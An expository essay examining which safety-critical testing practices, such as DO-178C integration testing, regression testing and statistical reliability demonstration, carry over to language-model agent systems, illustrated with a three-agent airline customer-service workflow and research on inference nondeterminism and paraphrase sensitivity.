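# Where safety-critical integration testing fails to transfer to language-model agent systems

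## How integrated safety-critical systems are tested, and what an agent system is

A safety-critical system, such as flight controls, car brakes or railway signals, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or damage the environment. Before such a system enters service, its makers need assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system meets its safety requirements. Much of that evidence comes from testing, in which engineers run the system, or parts of it, on chosen inputs and check whether it behaves as it should.

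SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, part of a reference guide to software engineering, defines software testing as checking for expected behaviour on a finite set of cases, selected from a domain of possible executions that is usually infinite. A passed test shows that a system behaved as expected in one execution, but passengers rely on it to do so in every later one. Industries such as aviation and car making have developed their testing practice around systems whose later behaviour can reasonably be inferred from test results. Companies now also build systems out of language models, programs that generate text and can operate other software. It is an open question how much of the older practice applies to these systems.

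### From single parts to the whole product

Engineers usually test in stages. In *5.10*, the chapter on test plans in NASA's software handbook, the smallest stage is the unit test, which exercises a single function or module in isolation to find coding errors and mishandled edge cases. An integration test exercises components together to find faults that tests of single components cannot show. For example, if one component reports airspeed in knots and another reads it as metres per second, each can pass its own unit tests because it does what its author intended, and the fault appears only when the two are connected.

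Testers can integrate the parts of a system in several ways. In top-down integration, they begin with the high-level modules and use stubs, which are simple stand-ins for the modules below. In bottom-up integration, they begin with the low-level modules and write drivers, which are small programs that call those modules in place of the higher-level ones. Teams can also connect everything at once, which NASA lists as "big bang" testing, or add one module at a time. Adding one at a time makes failures easier to diagnose because the newest connection is the likely cause. A NASA integration plan also covers timing, behaviour at boundaries and under stress, and confirmation that non-critical components cannot influence critical ones. System tests then check the complete product against its requirements in an environment close to the real one, and in acceptance tests the customer or future users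 decide whether the product meets their needs.

All of these stages need a standard to compare the observed behaviour with. In a requirements-based test, the tester starts from a written requirement and works out an input and an expected result without consulting the code. If the requirement is that a valid name and password let a user in, one test supplies a valid pair and another an invalid one. The expected result is the test oracle, the general term for whatever is used to judge whether observed behaviour is correct.

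The interface control document is the corresponding record for the boundary between two components. INCOSE (2016), the professional body for systems engineers, says the two sides need to know the characteristics of each system at the boundary, what crosses the boundary, and through what medium. For a data link, this means details such as the unit, range and format of every value. A good interface control document serves as an interface contract, which states what each side may assume and must guarantee in a way that lets engineers detect a violation. A line giving the unit of airspeed would have exposed the fault in the example above.

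After a change, engineers run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find out whether the change had unintended side effects. Repeating every test may take too long, so NASA's guidance allows a subset, such as a "key 10 percent", chosen to exercise as many critical functions as possible. Selecting a subset makes sense only if engineers can tell which functions a change might affect.

### DO-178C as the reference case

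The main guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, accepts compliance with DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to satisfy the airworthiness regulations for software (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

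How much work a developer must do depends on the software's assurance level, which is based on the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. Level D, for minor failure conditions, has 26, and Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none. Developers may replace the activities that DO-178C describes with other ways of meeting the objectives, if the certification authority agrees.

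*A Maturity Model Guidance Approach for Integration Testing of Avionics Software* (Güngör and Tarhan) describes three levels of testing under DO-178C. Low-level tests check small pieces of software against detailed requirements. Software integration tests check that components interact correctly and together satisfy the software requirements and architecture. Hardware/software integration tests run the software on the target computer, the machine that will fly. Developers must also write robustness tests, which feed the software abnormal inputs and conditions to check that it still responds correctly.

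The requirements behind these tests come in layers. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski describes high-level requirements as the intended behaviour of the software at its boundaries with the system. Developers refine these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly. Testers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. Higher assurance levels require more coverage. Level A, the highest, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each condition independently affects its decision.

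DO-178C barely explains why following it should make software safe. Holloway, at NASA, began to reconstruct the reasoning in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*. A separate safety process identifies the hazards and turns them into requirements. If those requirements cover everything needed for adequate safety, then software that meets them is adequately safe, and developers can concentrate on correctness. Holloway notes that correctness does not imply safety in general. It does here only because DO-178C assumes that the safety process has produced complete requirements.

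Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, completed the work for every assurance level. They set out DO-178C's implicit reasoning as arguments, each with a conclusion, premises, and a warrant (the reason the premises suffice for the conclusion). For Level D, the conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. The two premises are that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Without the first premise, software could meet its high-level requirements and still not perform its intended function. A supporting argument adds reasons for confidence in the evidence, drawn from processes such as planning, quality assurance and configuration management (controlling which version of each item is in use).

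Holloway and Graydon had difficulty finding the warrants. In many places, neither DO-178C nor its supporting material gave any reason why satisfying a group of objectives should be enough, so they could write down only that it was. Holloway thought that experience supports the adequacy of the implicit case, but found it difficult to analyse why the case is adequate. This matters for anyone who wants to use the same methods elsewhere, because a method that works for unstated reasons may stop working when those reasons no longer apply, without any warning from the method itself.

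### Agents, tools and handoffs in an airline workflow

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment. A program picks one fragment, appends it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. A tool is ordinary software that the model can call. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding code carries it out and returns the result as more text.

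An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions such as tool calls or messages until a task is done. An agent system consists of several agents, their tools and the ordinary code that connects them. In a handoff, one agent passes a task to another, along with text or data.

A small public example shows all of these parts. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, includes a customer-service workflow for an imaginary airline. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) uses it as a running example. The workflow has three agents. A triage agent receives the customer's request and has no tools except handoffs. It can pass the conversation to a question-answering agent, which may call a lookup tool, or to a seat-booking agent, which may call the `update_seat` tool. Both specialists can hand the conversation back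 to the triage agent, which makes four handoff paths. Each tool is permitted to only one agent.

The software that runs the agents is a short loop. In the outline given by Tessl, a site that documents software packages, the code sends the model the current agent's instructions and the message history. If the reply is a final answer, the loop ends. If it contains a handoff, the code switches to the receiving agent and starts again. If it contains a tool call, the code executes the tool and continues. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), such a loop can run for dozens or hundreds of steps in longer tasks, and one flawed early step can spoil many later ones.

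Suppose a customer asks to move to seat 14C. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that a handoff looks like any other tool to the model, so the triage agent makes the transfer by writing a tool call. By default, the receiving agent sees the entire conversation so far. AgentOps' *Airline Customer Service Agent*, which includes a copy of the code, shows that a function writes a flight number into a record shared by all the agents during the handoff. The number is random because the demonstration has no reservation database. The seat-booking agent has plain-English instructions to ask for a confirmation number, ask for the desired seat and then use its tool. Once the customer replies, the model writes a call to `update_seat` with both values. The tool stores them in the shared record, checks that a flight number is present and returns a confirmation sentence, without checking that seat 14C exists or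 is free.

The lookup tool is simpler still, and it has an integration fault. It searches the question for keywords in a fixed order, first "bag", then "seats" or "plane", then "wifi". The question "Do you have wifi?" returns the sentence about wifi, but "Is there wifi on the plane?" returns a description of the seating, because "plane" comes earlier in the order. The agent writes the text that goes into the tool, and it may phrase the same request differently at different times. A unit test of the tool with the single word "wifi" would pass, and so would a test that the agent calls the tool when a customer asks about wifi. Neither would catch the fault because, as with the knots and the metres per second, it lies in the connection between the two parts, here the agent and the tool.

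The airline workflow is not safety-critical, because a wrong seat is only a nuisance. But a safety-critical system could have the same structure. If `update_seat` changed a hospital prescription instead, the three agents and four handoff paths could stay as they are. The usual stages of testing also fit the workflow easily. One can test each tool as a unit, then an agent with its tool, then the three agents together, and finally the deployed service. It is harder to judge how much confidence a pass at each stage justifies.

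### Five premises behind a passed test

A passed test is evidence about behaviour in service if five premises hold:

1. Behaviour is repeatable: the same input in the same state gives the same behaviour each time.
2. Engineers can detect it when one component breaks the terms of its interface with another.
3. Engineers can tell how much of the implementation the tests exercised.
4. The conditions of use have known bounds, and the tests represent the conditions inside them.
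5. The configuration that passed the tests is the configuration that runs in service.

DO-178C does not list these premises. They are a reconstruction of what a tester relies on, much like Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of the wider case for airborne software. Each premise supports a different part of the inference from test results to behaviour in service. If a test is not repeatable, a pass is little evidence about the next run. If interface violations go unnoticed, a test may pass despite a faulty exchange that happened to do no damage in that run. If nobody knows how much of the implementation the tests reached, the rest could contain any fault. A pass is also weak evidence about conditions of a different kind from those tested, or about another version of the software.

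A flight-control computer comes close to satisfying all five. Many times a second, it reads the pilot's controls and the aircraft's sensors, calculates positions for the control surfaces and sends out commands. The code is fixed and does not learn. Engineers also insist on repeatability. NASA's *SWE-186* requires project managers to assure that unit test results are repeatable, which NASA's related guidance defines as getting identical results when a test is rerun under the same conditions. Repeatability is still only approximate, because small differences in timing between parallel processes can change an outcome. SWEBOK cautions that an input value alone may not specify a test, because a complex, nondeterministic system can react to the same input in different ways. Avionics engineers reduce this variation by fixing the order and timing of the computer's tasks.

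The computer's interfaces carry mostly numbers and status codes. If an interface control document gives the permitted range for an angle and the rate at which new values arrive, a few lines of code can detect a value that is out of range or late. A sensor that fails while sending plausible values is harder to catch, which is one reason aircraft carry several sensors for the same quantity and compare their readings.

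Coverage is measurable because a program has a finite number of statements and decisions, which programmers wrote to meet particular requirements, and tools can record which of them ran during the tests. According to Holloway, this analysis also exposes code that doesn't correspond to any requirement, which could otherwise perform unintended functions. A statement can run and still be incorrect, so coverage shows only which parts of the program the tests exercised.

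The conditions of use are wide but limited. Designers specify the speeds, altitudes, loads and temperatures within which the aircraft may operate, and pilots are trained to stay within them. For automated driving, car makers similarly define an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work and for which they offer evidence. Unforeseen situations still occur. The premise depends heavily on engineers having identified the situations that matter and written requirements for them during the earlier safety process.

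Configuration control is perhaps the most concrete of the five. Under the FAA's guidance, developers should protect software that maintenance staff load into an aircraft against corruption and partial loading, and prevent anyone from accidentally enabling the loading function during flight. Staff should be able to verify the software's part number once it is in the equipment, which gives them a chance to notice if someone has installed the wrong part. If a developer modifies approved software, a change impact analysis must establish how far the effects extend and what verification the modified software needs.

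The standard is not too strict for agent systems just because aviation itself meets it only approximately. The approximation is tolerable in aviation because engineers know roughly where it fails and have added safeguards at those points, such as duplicate sensors and robustness tests. If a premise fails by a wide or unmeasured margin, engineers have no comparable basis for adding a safeguard or deciding how far to discount a passing test result. Traditional software and agent systems differ by degree on several separate scales, and an agent system may do well on one and badly on another. Huo and colleagues draw a sharper contrast, describing traditional software as deterministic and agents as fundamentally non-deterministic, which overstates the uniformity of traditional software, as SWEBOK's caution suggests.

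### When a testing practice transfers

A practice transfers if we can still infer safe behaviour in service from its result when the system under test is an agent system. Being able to carry out the practice is not enough, because a team can run almost any kind of test on the airline workflow and get a report full of passes, even if those passes are not evidence of safe behaviour. When one of the five premises fails, we can reach one of three verdicts on a practice, depending on how the failure affects the inference.

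The practice still works if its inference remains valid, either because the inference never relied on the failed premise or because the premise is still true of the part under test. For example, a unit test of `update_seat` supplies a confirmation number, a seat and a shared record containing a flight number, then inspects the record. No language model takes part, so any irregularity in the agents does not affect the result.

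The practice needs redesign if the inference fails in its present form but engineers can restore it by changing the procedure or drawing a weaker conclusion that the evidence supports. For example, the triage agent might receive a seat request in a test and make the correct handoff. If the same request could produce a different handoff next time, one pass does not establish that the routing works. Repeated runs might support a different claim, about how often the routing works, which would need a different pass mark.

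The practice is inapplicable if the failed premise means that its measurements are no longer related to how the system behaves, and no change of procedure can restore that relationship. For example, counting executed statements would be inapplicable to any component that executed the same statements whether it behaved well or badly. An inapplicable practice provides no evidence that the system is safe or unsafe, so that evidence has to come from another method.

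Each verdict applies to a practice and a claim about a particular part of the system, so one practice can receive more than one verdict. Rerunning old tests after a programmer edits `update_seat` is regression testing of ordinary code, and survives. Rerunning them after a change to the seat-booking agent's English instructions may need redesign, because the results could differ even if nothing had changed.

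## What a passed test shows when the same input can give different behaviour

If a system is repeatable, one passed test shows what it will do whenever it gets the same input in the same state; otherwise, a pass shows only that the system can behave correctly on that input. Engineers can remove much of the variation in an agent system's behaviour, though doing so has drawbacks. What a pass then shows depends on which of several related properties they have ensured.

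### Determinism, repeatability, predictability and robustness

A computation is deterministic if everything that goes into it fixes the result. Testers can check repeatability, the first of the five premises, only for the inputs and state they control. A deterministic system can therefore be unrepeatable for a tester who does not control everything that goes into the computation.

Predictability and robustness are distinct from repeatability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues adapted both ideas from safety-critical engineering. They call an agent predictable if its confidence is a good indicator of whether it has succeeded. An agent that fails at random on a tenth of its tasks, but reports low confidence on exactly those, is predictable but not repeatable. Robustness is how well an agent performs despite changes in the input or surroundings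 that should make no difference, such as a paraphrase or a new date format. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as how performance changes under paraphrases, tool failures and mild shifts.

None of these properties is the same as correctness. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of a task that succeeds in a share p of its runs as (2p − 1)², which is 0 if half the runs succeed and 1 if they all succeed or all fail. Repeatable error is common in practice. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked several models each question of a multiple-choice test ten times. At a low randomness setting, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 98% of the questions. On 18% of all the questions, that repeated answer was wrong.

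### Three sources of variation

The first source is deliberate random sampling. A language model computes a score for each possible next token, or fragment of text. The serving program divides the scores by a setting called the temperature and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by the total. It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at temperature zero the program always takes the top one.

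Setting the temperature to zero isn't always possible, and it can make an agent perform worse without making its results repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have no temperature setting for users to change. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of 500 software-repair tasks. One agent solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Its score at zero still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% over ten identical trials. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

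Much of the variation that remains at temperature zero comes from rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three digits of precision, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Every score a model computes depends on a very large number of such sums.

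Other people's requests can change the order of the additions. A server processes many requests together, as a batch, to make full use of its GPUs, the parallel processors that run most models. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up a whole sum. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end, which changes the order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature zero. The server's calculation is deterministic, since an identical batch gives identical numbers, but an individual user cannot reliably repeat it because they cannot see or control the rest of the batch.

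Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace: 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

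The company then replaced the routines that perform long sums with batch-invariant ones, whose result for one request does not depend on how many other requests share the batch. For example, an ordinary routine may split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 to keep the cores busy, and use a different number of parts when the load changes. The batch-invariant version always splits the sum into parts of 256 terms, with a shorter one at the end, so the additions happen in the same order at any load. With these routines, all 1,000 texts were identical.

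Rounding differences are tiny, and most never affect the text. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) looked for where these differences matter. They ran small open models on a single GPU, 50 times for each configuration, with other prompts in the same batch, and recorded the probabilities of the leading candidate tokens. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly varied. The variation was significant between about 0.2 and 0.8, and it grew with batch size.

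Softmax explains the pattern. If there are only two candidate tokens, the probability p of the first depends on the difference between their scores, and a small change in that difference changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. Increasing the difference by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.525, but raises 0.99 only to about 0.991. The scores varied by similar amounts throughout, so the probabilities changed most where the model had more than one likely token.

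In the airline workflow, rounding is therefore unlikely to redirect a customer whose request is clear. If the model behind the triage agent gives the seat-booking handoff a probability of 0.99, a small disturbance leaves that handoff far ahead. Rounding is more likely to change the outcome when two handoffs have nearly equal probabilities, which probably happens with the unclear requests that a tester would most want to examine. Fu and colleagues suggest that testers could find such decisions without many repeats by using the token probabilities from a single run to see how sensitive the output is. Their experiments do not cover large models spread over several GPUs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs can also change a model's responses, and that early rounding differences can grow into different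 chains of reasoning.

The third source lies outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the random numbers cannot keep a database row or a web page unchanged, or prevent a timeout. A tool's result depends on both the agent's call and the state of whatever the tool acts on. If `update_seat` checked a real seat map, the same call could succeed in the morning and fail in the afternoon. Even the ordinary code in the demonstration behaves differently between runs, because it uses a random flight number. Two runs can therefore leave different records even when the agents produce identical text.

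### What deterministic serving costs

Each of the three sources of variation has a remedy. Testers can reset a database before every run or replace a live service with a stub, as they do for ordinary software. They can also fix the seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers. Removing the numerical variation requires changing the serving software, which makes the model slower.

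In Thinking Machines Lab's trial, 1,000 short replies from a small model took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with an improved deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster implementation in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Its average slowdown was about 34%, with most cases between 25% and 45%. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, which makes sampled output repeatable even above temperature zero.

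An operator may not need to accept this slowdown on every request. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at normal speed, checks it with a computation of fixed shape, and goes back to correct any difference. Only requests that need repeatable output are checked. On one workload, throughput stayed within 8% of ordinary serving when between 5% and 50% of requests needed repeatable output. The slowdown grows with that share, and *CoRun* (2026) favours padding, a simpler method, when all requests need repeatable output.

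The remaining obstacles are mostly practical. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. For vLLM, another serving program, the *Batch Invariance* documentation describes the feature as still under development, with some multi-GPU cases unsupported. *Vosti* (2026) goes beyond repeated trials and sets out conditions under which a request's output provably does not depend on batching or on reusing stored results. Companies that rent a model through a provider are in a weaker position. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed usually cannot remove the variation in a managed service. A safety-critical operator that runs its own model could reasonably accept a slowdown of a third, and would then satisfy the first premise for the model itself.

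### Identical on every repeat, different when reworded

Suppose a tester at the airline keeps the flight number constant and sends "Please move me to seat 14C" with a confirmation number. The triage agent hands the conversation to the seat-booking agent, which calls `update_seat` with the right values. The tester repeats the request 1,000 times and gets the same text, handoff and tool call every time.

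A customer then writes, "Is 14C free? I'd like to sit there instead." This time the triage agent hands the conversation to the question-answering agent, which calls the lookup tool and replies with a description of the cabin. The seat does not change, and it still does not change if the tester sends the same message 1,000 times. The passed test gave no warning of this failure, even though the workflow is perfectly repeatable.

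If a deterministic system passes a test 1,000 times with the same input and seed, the repeats after the first only confirm that the serving software works as intended. Further evidence about the agents has to come from different inputs. Engineers who test a flight-control computer can often extend a result to nearby inputs, because they can see in the code that one formula covers a range of angles and where the next threshold lies. Nobody can yet tell from a language model's internal numbers which requests it will handle the same way.

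Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, go further and argue against determinism as a default goal. They distinguish identical output, a stable distribution of outputs, and stable meaning, and consider the last two more useful. Their experiments suggest that a single deterministic run hides rare failures, and that models which look reliable on a standard prompt often fail on paraphrases. The hidden failures matter less if the service is deterministic too, since a response that the server never generates for a given request cannot harm the customer who sends it. Failures on paraphrases still matter, because customers choose their own words. Stable meaning is also closer to what a safety test needs, because differences in how the seat-booking agent words a confirmation matter far less than differences in which seat it books.

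*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of repeating a question and varying it separately. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants, with changes such as new names, reordered clauses or a different visual layout. The variants require the same reasoning, although the correct answer may change. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would succeed on one try, on four tries at the same question, and on four tries at all four questions in a family.

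| Model | One try | Four tries, same question | Four tries at each of four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Repeating the same question lowers their scores only slightly, and most of the drop comes with the variants. Some of that drop is expected because sixteen successes are harder to achieve than four. If success on one variant were independent of success on the others, Gemini 4 Carbon would pass 77.4% of the families, and it actually passed 80.5%. If its failures came from a missing ability, they would cluster in particular families and the gap between those two figures would be much wider. A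 model's success on one version of a question is therefore only weak evidence that it will succeed on the next.

Deterministic serving would not have closed this gap. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes answered correctly. Determinism would not change the results for the first group. In the second, the model would always get each question right or always get it wrong, and the tester would not know which until they asked it.

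The percentages do not apply directly to an airline's customers. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors. On the text-only families, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strictest measure. The models also answered in a single turn, without tools.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents in a setting closer to the seat request. They ran 15 models released between 2024 and mid-2026 on tasks that included simulated airline customer service, with five repeats and five paraphrases of each. They also made tools fail at random and changed the format of tool responses. Most models handled the faults and new formats well. Sensitivity to rewording differed widely between models, and the newest ones were only modestly better. A conventional robustness test of the airline workflow,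 which feeds it timeouts and malformed data, could therefore give good results and miss sensitivity to rewording, the weakness that matters most to its customers.

### Why variation in avionics is easier to accept

Aviation engineers could fairly object that their own systems vary too. Programs running at once on a multicore processor share memory, so how long one takes depends on what the others are doing. Similarly, a model server's answer to one user depends on the other requests in the batch. If certified aircraft can carry such processors, it may seem unfair to demand identical behaviour from agents.

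As the objection says, a system can be safe even if its behaviour varies, but engineers must justify a bound on the variation and show that everything inside the bound is acceptable. Suppose a control task must finish within 10 milliseconds, and engineers have shown, by analysing the code and loading the other cores heavily, that it never takes more than 7. The task may take 4 milliseconds in one cycle and 6 in the next, but the control surfaces still receive the correct commands in time. A pass at one timing therefore supports a conclusion about the others. Such a bound can be hard to establish on a multicore processor, and engineers often have to restrict what the other cores may do before they can defend it. If they cannot defend it, the variation undermines their tests as well.

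It may be possible to bound the rounding errors in the model's scores, but that wouldn't bound the agent's behaviour, because handoffs are discrete and a very small change in a score can replace one with another. Rewording is harder to account for, because nobody has a measure of distance between requests that guarantees sufficiently similar ones will lead to the same action.

Engineers can sometimes limit what an agent can do by adding a safeguard outside the model. If `update_seat` changed a seat only after the customer had pressed a button to confirm it, a wrong handoff could waste the customer's time but could not move anyone to an unwanted seat. That safeguard would be ordinary code, which engineers can test with ordinary methods. Where no such safeguard is possible, they can estimate how often the agent takes the wrong action, and the number of runs matters for that estimate.

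### What recording and replaying a run can show

Engineers usually want to reproduce a failed run, but sending an agent system the same request again may not reproduce the failure, so they need a recording. Hydari and Iqbal list what has to stay fixed: the text the model received (including any retrieved documents and stored memory), the available tools, the random numbers, and the tools' responses. For the airline workflow, the recording would also include the flight number the handoff function generated.

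Engineers can use the recording in two ways. The first is to play back the agents' recorded messages and tool calls without running a model. This tests the ordinary code around the agents, and it is as repeatable as any other software test if the stored data and the clock are fixed. Suppose an agent reversed two digits and put a customer in seat 41C on an aircraft with 30 rows. A programmer adds a check to `update_seat` that the seat exists, then replays the recorded call. If the tool now rejects the call, the programmer knows that the check stops this error whenever the same call arrives, whatever led the agent to make it.

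Alternatively, engineers can run the model live and supply the recorded tool responses and customer messages. This shows what the agent does at a given point in the conversation, for example after an edit to its instructions. The method works only while the new run follows the old one. If the seat-booking agent asks the customer to confirm the row number, the recording contains no reply, and a tool response recorded for seat 41C is no use when the agent asks for 14C. To continue, the engineers need a working copy of the tool and a person or program to play the customer. They also need the same model, which the provider may have replaced.

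Replay is therefore strong evidence of what happened in one run and how ordinary code handles it, but much weaker evidence of what the agents will do next. Even if a correct seat change replays perfectly a hundred times, the replays cover only one customer's wording and one state of the aircraft's seat map.

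## How much repeated testing can establish

A single passed run shows that the airline workflow can book the right seat. Its operator also needs to know how often it will book the wrong one, which testers can estimate by running many requests and counting the failures. The number of runs determines how low a failure rate they can claim.

### From a verdict to a failure rate

Suppose the workflow fails on a share p of requests and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n pass, testers conventionally reject every value of p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest remaining value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

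Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, because a workflow that failed on 1% of requests would complete 300 without a failure only 4.9% of the time. Thirty clean runs give a bound of about 10%, and 3,000 give a bound of about 0.1%.

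The approximation is inaccurate when n is very small, but the equation still holds. For n = 1, the equation gives a bound of 95%, so a single pass rules out only a system that fails almost every time. A plan that tolerates one failure needs about 470 runs instead of 300 to support a failure rate below 1%. Testers have to choose the plan in advance. If they start with 300 runs and, after a failure, continue until the results meet the target, they will accept a bad system more than 5% of the time.

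### Eight successes in a row

An agent that succeeds on 90% of its runs has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, since 0.9⁸ is 0.43. To have a 90% chance of eight straight successes, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of its runs.

Researchers who evaluate agents use two measures of repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. At a 90% success rate per attempt, pass@8 is almost 100% and pass^8 is 43%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can check eight drafts and keep one that works. An airline customer gets only one attempt, and the agent must also succeed for the next customer, so pass^k is closer to the measure needed to support a safety claim.

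The result also depends on how the failures are spread across requests. Suppose nine out of ten requests always succeed and the tenth always fails. The average success rate is still 90%, and there is still a 43% chance that eight customers with different, randomly chosen requests all get the right result. But if a tester picks one request at random and repeats it eight times, there is a 90% chance that all eight runs succeed. Repeating a few requests can therefore make a system look more dependable than it would be for a series of different customers.

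### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's best-known safety target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The rule of three applies to hours as well as runs, so demonstrating that rate by testing would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions and calculated the expected wait for a single failure. It is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years even with 10,000. They add that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

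Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run without failure should give even odds that it will run for the same length of time again before failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, the odds of another 1,000 are even. Anyone who wants even odds of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must essentially believe the system is that reliable before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini did not think the billion-hour target unreasonable in itself, because meeting it would still leave about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

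Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten testing time enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen below 0.001 as programmers removed bugs. They estimated that the program would reach the target after the removal of 23 bugs, but that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, which leaves those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. They also point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so engineers regain confidence only by running the repaired version for a long time without failure. The same applies to an agent after someone edits its instructions, because its earlier failure-free runs were of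 a different version.

The expected testing time also depends on how often a system acts. A flight-control program processes ten or more inputs a second, so a limit on failures per hour becomes a far stricter limit per input. For a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, Butler and Finelli calculated an expected testing time of only 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because systems with so few inputs are not usually real-time, but some agent systems may fit this description. If an agent made one critical decision a day, the billion-hour target would require about 125 million clean runs, which a large company could do in parallel if each run cost little.

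The number of runs would then no longer be the main source of doubt. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and noted that fast computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Confidence then depends mainly on whether the test harness (the software that runs the tests) and the test oracle are trustworthy. If the oracle overlooks one kind of failure, further runs will not reveal it.

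### What aviation relies on instead

The aviation industry does not claim to have demonstrated such rates by testing software. Littlewood and Strigini quote the DO-178 guidance of the time, which said that methods for estimating the probability of software errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. The guidance therefore set no numerical limit for software errors and called for disciplined development instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most critical level but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

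Littlewood and Strigini were dissatisfied with aviation's answer because nobody had shown that following good practice produces the required failure rate. In 2011 they refined this objection, arguing that good practice is evidence that the software may contain no faults, which is different from evidence that it fails at a particular low rate.

Engineers can also choose an architecture in which no single piece of software needs an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini report that, under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower overall failure rate had to add separate safety mechanisms. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if few components interact and they do so in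 simple ways.

An operator can also put an agent behind a separate safety mechanism, but the argument from disciplined development is much weaker for a language model. That argument relies on a real possibility that careful engineers have left no faults, which isn't credible for a model that visibly fails on some of its tasks. Testing therefore has to provide more of the evidence for an agent than for flight-control code.

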